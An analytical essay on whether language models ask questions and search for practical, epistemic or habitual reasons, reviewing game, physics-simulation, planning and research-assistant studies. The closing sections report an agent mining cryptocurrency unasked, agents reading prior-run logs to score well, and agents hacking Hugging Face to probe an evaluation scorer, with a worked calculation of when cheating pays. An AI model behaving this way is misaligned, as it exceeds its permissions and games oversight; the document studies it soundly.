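A language model's purpose in asking a question is harder to identify than that of a short program with readable code. The model has learned from human writing that contains many good questions, so it might ask useful ones out of habit rather than for a purpose. Researchers can look for this difference in games and simulations, where they know the hidden facts and can calculate each question's value.

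### Collaborative Battleship

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, adapted the board game Battleship for two players on the same team. The Captain has to sink ships hidden under an 8-by-8 grid of tiles. On each turn, the Captain either shoots at a tile or asks the Spotter a question in ordinary language. The Spotter sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. The Captain has at most 40 shots and 15 questions, and asking a question does not use up a shot.

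To score a question, the researchers express it as a short computer program and run it on a sample of boards that fit what the Captain has learned so far. This gives the probability p that the true answer is yes. They also allow for a Spotter who makes a mistake with probability ε, which they set at 0.1. The expected information gain is then

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about something that has probability x. The second term removes the part due to chance, which here comes from the Spotter's mistakes. A question scores highest, at 0.53 bits, when yes and no are equally likely. It scores zero if the Captain could already work out the true answer.

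Grand and colleagues use a different quantity, the chance of a hit, to decide between asking and shooting. A language model suggests several questions, and their procedure picks the one with the highest expected information gain. It then estimates the chance that the Captain's best shot would hit once the question is answered, and multiplies this by 0.95 as a small penalty for delay. The Captain asks only if the result is higher than the chance of a hit now.

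Suppose the last tile of a ship must be either to the left or to the right of a tile the Captain has already hit. If both are equally likely, asking "Is it on the left?" raises the next shot's chance of a hit from 0.5 to 0.9. The Captain should ask, since 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 is more than 0.5. But if the Captain is already 90% confident that the tile is on the left, the Captain should shoot. The question would still provide 0.21 bits, but the chance of a hit would stay at 0.9. Even a no would only make both sides equally likely, so the Captain could shoot left whatever the answer.

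The researchers collected 126 games from 42 people. Pairs who asked more questions tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.68. Three language models then played as Captain on the same 18 boards. The targeting score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a Captain hits more of the ship tiles and wastes fewer shots.

| Model | Score unaided | Score with all the Bayesian procedures | Unaided questions with no information gain |
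|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.37 | 0.76 | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.78 | 14.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | Not tested, because of the cost | Rare |

When the researchers compared games on the same board, Llama-4-Scout beat people 8% of the time without the procedures and 82% of the time with them. With the procedures, it also beat unaided GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

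This improvement also required a procedure for working out where to shoot, because the two weaker models could not turn the answers into good shots. Choosing questions by information gain alone nearly eliminated useless questions but raised these models' scores by less than 0.03.

People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions a game and saved some for later. The unaided weaker models used nearly all of the 15 allowed, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them at the start, which looks like a routine. GPT-5's questions look more purposeful, but we can't tell from the game what the purpose was, because questions that give the Captain a lot of information about the board usually also help to sink ships, and the payoffs were the same in every game.

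### DiscoverPhysics

Scientific experiments are harder to choose because the investigator may not know what the possibilities are. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds for *DiscoverPhysics*, with laws of motion that differ from the real world's. In some, gravity weakens with distance in an unfamiliar way. In others, a force changes over time or invisible particles pull on the visible ones.

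A language model investigates one world at a time. In each round, it can place test particles and choose their positions, velocities, charges and measurement times. A simulator returns slightly noisy measurements. After a fixed number of rounds, the model must explain the law in words and write a program that predicts how new particles will move. It passes if its prediction error is below 10% of the variation in the particles' paths and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model marks the explanation against a guide written by experts.

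Eleven models made five attempts at each world. The two best were well ahead of the rest:

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five | Average explanation score | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.010 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 36% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 9% | 0.28 | 2.8 |

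None of the other seven models passed more than two worlds, and four passed none.

Even the best models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as an extra dimension, three kinds of particle or an equivalent of dark matter. Wiemann and colleagues say the models failed mainly because they experimented too little. In one example, the model took measurements at too few different times to notice that the force was changing.

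Such a model might still have been choosing experiments by their expected information gain. An agent can calculate that gain only over the hypotheses it has thought of. If the force is constant under all of them, the agent expects to learn nothing new by measuring it again later, so it will not discover its mistake that way. The researchers found that GPT-5.5 most often failed because it did not consider the right kind of law. Claude Opus 4.7 failed for more varied reasons, including poor experimental design.

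The researchers also ran a version in which a computer placed the particles at random and the model only interpreted the results. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments, so these two leading models must have been selecting experiments that taught them more than random ones. Choosing made little difference for the open-source models. An agent that wanted to learn would select more informative experiments, but so might a model that had picked up good laboratory habits from textbooks, such as changing one thing at a time.

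GPT-5.5's predictions had about a fifth of the error of Claude Opus 4.7's, but its explanations were slightly worse. When the researchers varied the number of rounds, GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving noticeably after four rounds, while its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a law early and then adjusting the numbers in it. A flexible formula can closely fit the paths of particles without identifying what causes their motion.

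Wanting to be accurate would not by itself close this gap, because it does not determine how much each question matters. Someone who only wants to predict where the particles will go next could reasonably stop experimenting once they have the formula, while someone who wants to know whether there are invisible particles should continue. The instructions asked both models to find the underlying law, so GPT-5.5 seems to have stopped before reaching the goal it was given.

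### Facts that change the plan

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models ask about what matters for a decision. They gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, with records that were incomplete or out of date. A simulated operator knew the missing facts but answered only questions about particular things, such as a named vehicle. The researchers modelled its replies on those of 19 people who had played the same role.

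They calculated how much each missing fact could matter from the loss that the safest plan might still suffer:

importance = min over plans of max(loss if the records are right, loss if the missing fact is true)

In one task, two vehicles give people rides. The records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. For an agent that has only the records, this fact has an importance of 0.35. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. This "twin" fact sounds just as significant, but its importance is zero because the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true.

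A fact can affect profit without being worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, a change in the price of glucose syrup reduces the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best blend remains the same, so a planner who learned the new price would have no reason to change the blend.

The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. This preference for relevant facts disappeared on most of the largest tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best planner, asked 11 questions per task there but found only 37% of the relevant facts. Across all 43 tasks, its first plan was impossible to carry out 58% of the time. When the researchers supplied every fact at the start, no model's first plan was impossible on more than 28% of tasks.

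The comparison with twins is a little unfair to the models, because even an ideal agent would sometimes ask about a twin. Before asking about vehicle 2, an agent doesn't know that the answer will be 10:40. It might be 9:00, which could ruin the plan. But an ideal agent would not leave so many relevant facts undiscovered when asking carried no penalty. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly eight questions per task, although the operator could send up to 15 messages.

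### When to stop searching

If each question uses resources, an agent should stop asking when the next answer is worth less than the resources needed to get it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, examined this with a search tool that sometimes stopped working. Agents had eight actions to answer a factual question, and a failed search returned an unrelated paragraph. After each result, the researchers asked a separate copy of the agent whether it was useful.

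The agents recognized between 97% and 100% of the failing tool's results as useless, but most of them kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on no more than 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

When searches are free, an agent can reasonably keep searching, because it can always answer with its last action. These agents often used up their actions without answering, but the basic instructions did not mention the limit. In a fairer test, Zhang and colleagues stated the limit, gave 1 for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 for each search. The smaller models still waited until the last moment to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence, and only Qwen3-32B stopped searching partly in response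 to its own judgments.

In another test, which stated the limit but imposed no charge, the researchers doubled the number of actions from eight to sixteen. The smaller models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and searched about twice as much, but they were no more successful on a failing source. They were responding to the deadline rather than to what they had found. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted.

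Language models can sometimes work out when to stop gathering information if a problem includes all the necessary numbers. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) used a puzzle in which one of several boxes contains a prize. Each time the player checks a box, the value of the prize is multiplied by a discount, such as 0.8. The player should guess as soon as their credence in one box exceeds the discount. With two boxes at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, guessing is worth 0.7 and checking first is worth 0.8, so the player should check. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the player should guess at once.

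Qwen3-8B, one of the small models that kept searching in the previous study, could follow this rule when it was given the probabilities and allowed to reason. In more realistic tasks, where models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, standard prompting or training did not produce optimal behaviour, but supplying estimates of the probabilities helped.

Training on the payoff can also change when a model stops gathering information. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives an example in which a model could pay to inspect 14 options before choosing one. The original model found an option worth 93.29 early on but still inspected all 14, which cost 134 and left it with a loss of 40.71. After training, the model stopped after eight inspections, reasoning that more would probably cost more than they gained. Those eight cost 27, so it kept 66.29. This is a single example chosen for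 illustration, but concern for the payoff explains the trained model's behaviour better than a wish to know about every option.

Developers can instead put the calculation in a program around the model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, added a rule under which the system asks the user a question only if the expected benefit exceeds the burden of answering. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and booking flights, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned methods. But because the program judges whether an answer would improve the decision enough to justify asking, this result is weak evidence of what the model would seek by itself.

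### Changing only the payoffs

A better test would keep the model's uncertainty the same and change only what the answers are worth. Suppose a red ship is equally likely to be under either of two tiles, and a blue ship under either of two others. The Captain can ask an honest Spotter for the location of one ship, then gets one shot at each. The value of each question depends on the payoffs, but its information gain does not:

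| Payoff for a hit | Value of asking about the red ship | Value of asking about the blue ship | Information gain of either question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 10, blue 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Red 1, blue 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 bit |
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

A model that seeks information for its payoff should switch from asking about the red ship to asking about the blue one when the payoffs change, and should stop paying for answers when both payoffs are zero. If it asks about both ships equally throughout, and still pays when hits are worth nothing, an epistemic goal explains its behavior better. Telling the model where one ship is would help distinguish this goal from habit, because a question about that ship would then have no information gain. If the model's questions follow neither the payoffs nor the information gain, the simplest explanation is that it is repeating a pattern from its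 training text.

In *Does the utility of information influence sampling behavior?*, Markant and Gureckis (2012) made a similar comparison with people. They had 16 students search a grid for a hidden letter and try to keep their scores as low as possible. Each tile a student uncovered added one point, and each mistake in the final drawing of the letter added two. The tile with the highest information gain, meaning the one that would best narrow down the possibilities, was often different from the one that would keep the score lowest. The students' choices fitted information gain better.

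Payoffs also affect how people seek information, however. *Costly information sampling* (2019) found that people gathered less information when it cost more, though almost all still gathered too much. Karni, Daw and Niv (2024), in *How goals affect information seeking*, found that telling people in advance how they would be tested changed what they chose to examine. A person with a practical goal may therefore use information gain as a rough guide to what will be useful. If a language model did the same, its questions would not prove that it wanted knowledge for its own sake.

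The evidence so far supports different explanations for different models. Habit is the simplest explanation for the weaker models, which ask questions they could answer themselves and keep using a tool they have judged useless. GPT-5 in Battleship and Claude Opus 4.7 in the simulated worlds chose highly informative questions or experiments, which is consistent with either an epistemic or a practical goal. Newer models' small preference for relevant facts in the planning tasks is some evidence that their questions depend on the decision they have to make. The clearest signs that payoffs influence a model's choices come from models that were given the probabilities or trained on the payoff.

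None of these experiments with language models changed the payoffs while keeping the information gain of every question the same. Until someone does this with a strong model, its good questions could reflect a practical goal, an epistemic goal or a well-learned habit. The test should use an unfamiliar game, so that the model cannot copy questions people have asked before. It should also include some questions with random answers, because a model drawn to unpredictable answers could otherwise seem to be seeking information. Markant and Gureckis found that people are often drawn to what they cannot predict, in *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning*.

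## Web-research assistants trained to find the right answer

The developers of a web-research assistant choose its payoff by training it on questions with known answers and rewarding it for getting them right. A search then has value in the decision-theoretic sense, because it can change the assistant's answer. It is less clear whose goal this value serves. The goal could be the user's or the assistant's, or the searches might just be an effect of the reward, with no goal behind them.

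### From a question to a report

Most companies keep the workings of their research assistants secret. An exception is the system in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which the Chinese company Alibaba released for anyone to download. It is a language model with five tools, which let it search the web, open pages, search Google Scholar, run Python code and read files. It works in a loop:

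1. It writes down its reasoning about what it knows so far and what to do next.
2. It uses a tool, for example by sending a query to the search engine.
3. It reads the result, which may change its plan.
4. It repeats these steps until it writes a report for the user instead of using another tool.

A long search can produce more text than the model can take in at once. In one mode, the assistant therefore keeps only the question, a running report that it rewrites at every step, and its latest action and result. The report serves roughly the same purpose as credences in decision theory, because it carries forward what the assistant has learned.

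The loop doesn't calculate what another search would be worth. The model chooses when to write an answer, and the assistant then stops. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a similar assistant explicit instructions for this choice. After every result, the model must think and then either make one more tool call, if it needs more evidence, or answer, if the evidence is sufficient. The instructions don't define "sufficient", but they do call for comprehensive, detailed answers.

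### Training on right answers

Tongyi DeepResearch began as a general language model with 30.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Its developers first trained it to continue machine-written examples of planning, reasoning and choosing between actions. They then trained it to imitate complete searches by other strong models, leaving out the poor searches. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model searched for answers itself.

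The reward in this last stage is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The quality of the sources and the speed of the search don't affect it. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so training makes every choice in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every choice in the other six less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight attempts had the same result, the weights would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that question. The developers therefore left out questions that the model always or never got right, and replaced questions as it mastered them.

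A program wrote the questions by linking facts from the web, then made the wording less specific so the answers were harder to find. The developers tested their methods on an offline 2024 copy of Wikipedia before the final training on the real web.

In September 2025, they compared the finished assistant with other systems. The figures are percentages of correct answers to difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam), questions about obscure facts on the web (BrowseComp) and general tasks for an assistant (GAIA):

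| System | Humanity's Last Exam | BrowseComp | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 32.9 | 43.4 | 70.9 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 26.6 | 51.5 | 67.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 24.9 | 49.7 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 63.1 |

Tongyi DeepResearch did well for its size, though both OpenAI systems beat it on BrowseComp. It found the answer to 59.6% of BrowseComp questions at least once in three attempts, compared with 43.4% in an average attempt, so its success seems to have depended partly on which searches it happened to try.

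### What a search is worth

If the right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward from answering immediately is the assistant's highest credence in any candidate answer. The value of a search is the expected increase in that highest credence.

Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.5 in answer A, 0.3 in B and 0.2 in C. If it answers now, it should say A, for an expected reward of 0.5. One search would show whether A is right. If the search shows that A is wrong, the assistant's credence in B rises to 0.6. Its expected reward with the search is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the search is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

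Another search would eliminate either B or C but reveal nothing about A. The assistant would then have a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in the remaining alternative, so its expected reward would still be 0.5. This search is worth nothing by itself, even though its expected information gain is 0.49 bits. But if the assistant does both searches, it is certain to find the right answer, so eliminating B or C is worth 0.2 to an assistant that will also check A.

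*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a paper on training models to question users, points out that a reward given only at the end cannot distinguish a good intermediate question from a bad one. Similarly, in Tongyi DeepResearch's training, a pointless search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the search that found the answer. Over many attempts, pointless searches should get less credit than useful ones, because they appear in failures as often as in successes.

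Some developers reward each search separately. *IG-Search* (2026) bases the reward on how much more confident the model is in the correct answer when it reads the documents it found than when it reads random ones. If the probability of the correct answer is 0.3 with random documents and 0.6 with the retrieved ones, the reward is log₂(0.6/0.3), or 1 bit. If the retrieved documents lower the probability to 0.15, the reward is −1 bit.

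*IG-Search* notes that this is not information gain in Shannon's sense, because it depends on knowing the correct answer. But if the assistant's credences are well calibrated and the reward compares its confidence before and after the search, the average reward equals the expected information gain about the answer. In the example, checking A doubles the assistant's credence in whichever answer is correct, so it earns 1 bit. Eliminating B or C earns 0 if A is correct, 0.74 bits if B is and 1.32 bits if C is, for an average of 0.49 bits. A reward for each step can therefore encourage something like curiosity about a single question, even when the reward for the final answer is practical.

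Successful attempts tend to gather more of this kind of information. *CIGPO* (2026), which describes another such method, examined 3,972 attempts and found an average total gain of 4.06 for those with correct answers and 2.10 for those with wrong ones. This doesn't prove that better searching produced the correct answers, because gains may also be larger on easier questions. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) found a similar gap and uses the gains to choose which partial searches to continue during training.

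The 0-or-1 reward does not penalize searching, so any improvement in the chance of a right answer justifies another search until the assistant runs out of time or space. Tongyi DeepResearch's developers also excluded from training some attempts that ran out of space before reaching an answer, because including all the failures made training unstable. The model therefore could not learn from the excluded attempts to stop sooner.

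### Three accounts of whose goal it is

On one account, the practical goal belongs to the user. Someone choosing a hotel or checking a medical claim has a decision to make, and the assistant is a tool for making it, like a weather service's satellites. This account explains why people want such an assistant and why its findings have practical value. If the account is right, the assistant's searches should depend on what the user needs. It should search differently for a user who says that only hotels under $100 matter, and it shouldn't search at all for a user who has already booked.

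On another account, the reward shaped the assistant's behaviour without giving it a goal. No reference answer exists for a new question from a user, so the finished assistant has no reward to pursue. Training has only made it more likely to do the kinds of things that produced right answers during training. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, however, says that imitation alone tends to produce mimicry and that reinforcement learning gave the model "goal-directed planning". But the same training could instead produce a large collection of useful habits, as natural selection may have given starlings a preference for early information.

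The remaining account is that the assistant has a goal of its own. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, which designers build in, from implicit agency, which they do not intend. A loop that keeps a model acting until it finishes a task is an example of explicit agency. In LawZero's view, implicit agency comes from learning to imitate people who have goals, and reinforcement learning then strengthens it. LawZero cites a report by Alibaba researchers that one of the company's AI agents had used its processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked the agent to do this, so the user's goal doesn't easily explain it, but one incident doesn't show that the agent had a stable goal.

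An assistant could have a goal of its own and still serve the user, as a human researcher can want to do a good job for an employer. It also matters whether that goal is to give the true answer or the answer that earns a reward. The two are almost the same during training, but they can differ because a program has to decide what counts as correct. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, which answers "yes" if the report contains the correct answer anywhere. A report that gave two conflicting answers might satisfy this judge, but it would be of little use to someone who needed to know which was true.

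Suppose someone asks how many windows a building has. The reference answer is 3,800, but a recent survey found 3,900. This case and three others could help to separate the accounts:

| Change | If the assistant serves the user's goal | If it repeats trained habits | If its own goal is a high mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user no longer needs the answer | Stops | May continue | Continues if it will still receive a mark |
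| The user supplies convincing proof of the answer | Stops searching | May continue searching | Stops searching if the marker will accept that answer |
| The assistant learns that the marker expects an outdated answer | Reports 3,900 | Reports whatever its usual method finds | Reports 3,800 |
| Unfamiliar tools replace the usual ones | Looks for another way to help | Often fails | Looks for another way to get the mark |

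Scores on ordinary questions can't separate these accounts, since all three predict that a well-trained assistant will usually find the right answer.

### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure based on behaviour. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. The measure compares predictions based on a goal with predictions based on chance:

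goal-directedness = average log probability of the actions if the system pursues the goal − average log probability if it acts at random

The first term uses whichever level of skill gives the best predictions. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Someone who thinks the mouse moves at random gives each move a probability of 0.5, for an average log probability of −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on the cheese's position averages −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

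A mouse might score only 0.19 because it has little interest in cheese or because it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations in a study led from Google DeepMind. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

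(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance)

Applied to the mouse, this requires a separate test of whether it can smell where the cheese is:

| Correct direction when only smell matters | Goes towards the cheese | 2024 measure | 2025 measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.19 | 1 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |

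Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In the information-gathering task, a model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In a separate task, it only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used the errors from this task to simulate which blocks the model would choose if it measured just as carefully when building.

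Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulation gives 16.8 and the model's own towers average 16.2. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results were consistent with full goal-directedness on this task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure them again, but started building without doing so.

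The instructions set no penalty for measuring, so by Good's theorem another measurement could not have lowered the expected height of the tower. A model whose only goal was a tall tower, and which used its evidence well, would have had reason to keep measuring. But the models may have had other goals. Everitt and colleagues note that they tested only the goal in the instructions, and that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its towers were still well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

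The models in this study are now old, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because those often invented the results of their own actions. But the method would also suit research assistants. A developer could test how well an assistant judges the reliability of a single page, then test whether it applies that judgement during a long search. The agents that kept using a failing search tool did not apply theirs, since they had recognised that its results were useless.

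### Whether there is a goal to measure

Neither measure establishes what a research assistant's goal is. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher chooses to consider. They also prove that if a system's actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. A research assistant's searches affect its mark only through the evidence they produce. So an assistant that searches only to get a good mark, which is a practical goal, will appear at least as goal-directed towards having the right evidence for each question, which is an epistemic one.

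Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score shows only how well a formal model of a goal fits the system. One of their objections is that goals that differ in detail can produce the same observed behaviour. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that particular piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An assistant that finds right answers might likewise be pursuing the truth or a high mark.

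Their other main objection is that behaviour can be goal-directed even if no part of the system represents the goal. They cite research suggesting that mice learned how far they had progressed through a task without needing to represent its goal explicitly. A research assistant might similarly learn what a half-finished search looks like and what usually comes next.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. They did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of parameters can serve the same goal. But they admit that they may have failed because of how they read the parameters. The experiment also didn't examine what happens inside a network while it works, which might reveal more.

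Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism is convincing against anyone who treats one score as proof of a goal, but it is less damaging to comparisons across different conditions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal would still predict behaviour when conditions change, whereas a spurious one would predict it only in familiar conditions. If an assistant reported the outdated number of windows whenever it knew the marker expected it, and the true number whenever it knew the marker was up to date, a wish for high marks would explain this better than a wish to inform the user. Rajcic and Søgaard could still deny that the wish exists anywhere inside the system, but people who had to rely on its answers would have good reason to act as if it did.

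### Useful information outside the task

A narrow task doesn't limit where useful information can come from. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes an AI system that researchers at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built to discover the rules of simulated worlds. The system was supposed to find the rules by experiment, but in early runs, when the logs of previous attempts were visible, agents sometimes tried to read those instead.

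Rowstron and Chadha say that this was "not irrational", because old logs are useful evidence, and they don't regard it as moral cheating. But it spoiled the test, because runs that use each other's findings aren't independent, and an agent could score well without discovering anything. The researchers therefore isolated each run from the others.

Suppose an agent scores 1 for naming a rule correctly. Its chance of doing so is 0.2 now, 0.5 if it runs experiments, and 0.9 if it reads an old log, so the experiments are worth 0.3 and the log is worth 0.7. The formula for the value of information doesn't include whether the agent is supposed to have the information. If the agent would score zero whenever the researchers noticed it had read the log, an agent that cared only about its score would still read it unless the chance of their noticing was above 44%. At that chance, reading the log has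 an expected score of 0.56 × 0.9, or about 0.5, the same as running the experiments. An agent that shared the researchers' purpose would not read the log, because doing so would defeat the point of the test.

Information about the marker can be as valuable as information about the question. If an agent thinks two answers are equally likely to be correct, finding out which one is correct raises its chance of a good mark from 0.5 to 1, and so does finding out which one the marker will accept. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

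The people running an evaluation do not want agents to do this, so the user's goal explains it poorly. The behaviour fits the pursuit of a high score better, but it does not show whether the agents represented that goal or had acquired habits that served it. METR has called for independent investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, they could test whether changing the circumstances changed the behaviour.

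Developers can make some shortcuts less rewarding by choosing different training questions. *Dr. Free* (2026) describes a program that writes questions for research assistants and gets a higher reward when the full evidence supports the answer much better than any shortcut does. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 with all the evidence and 0.7 after reading only one of two necessary pages. The model learns little about combining sources from that question. A question is much more useful if the model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1 after reading the single page. This works for shortcuts that the developers have thought of, but ARIA's researchers learned about the old logs only when their agents tried to read them.

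A reward for one right answer limits how much information can be worth. An assistant that is already 90% sure can gain at most 0.1 in expected reward from further searching, whereas a machine rewarded for all learning could always gain more. But this limit restrains the assistant only if the reward also accounts for the downsides of searching. If it leaves out privacy, other people's computers and the assistant's instructions, even a gain of 0.01 would justify disregarding them.
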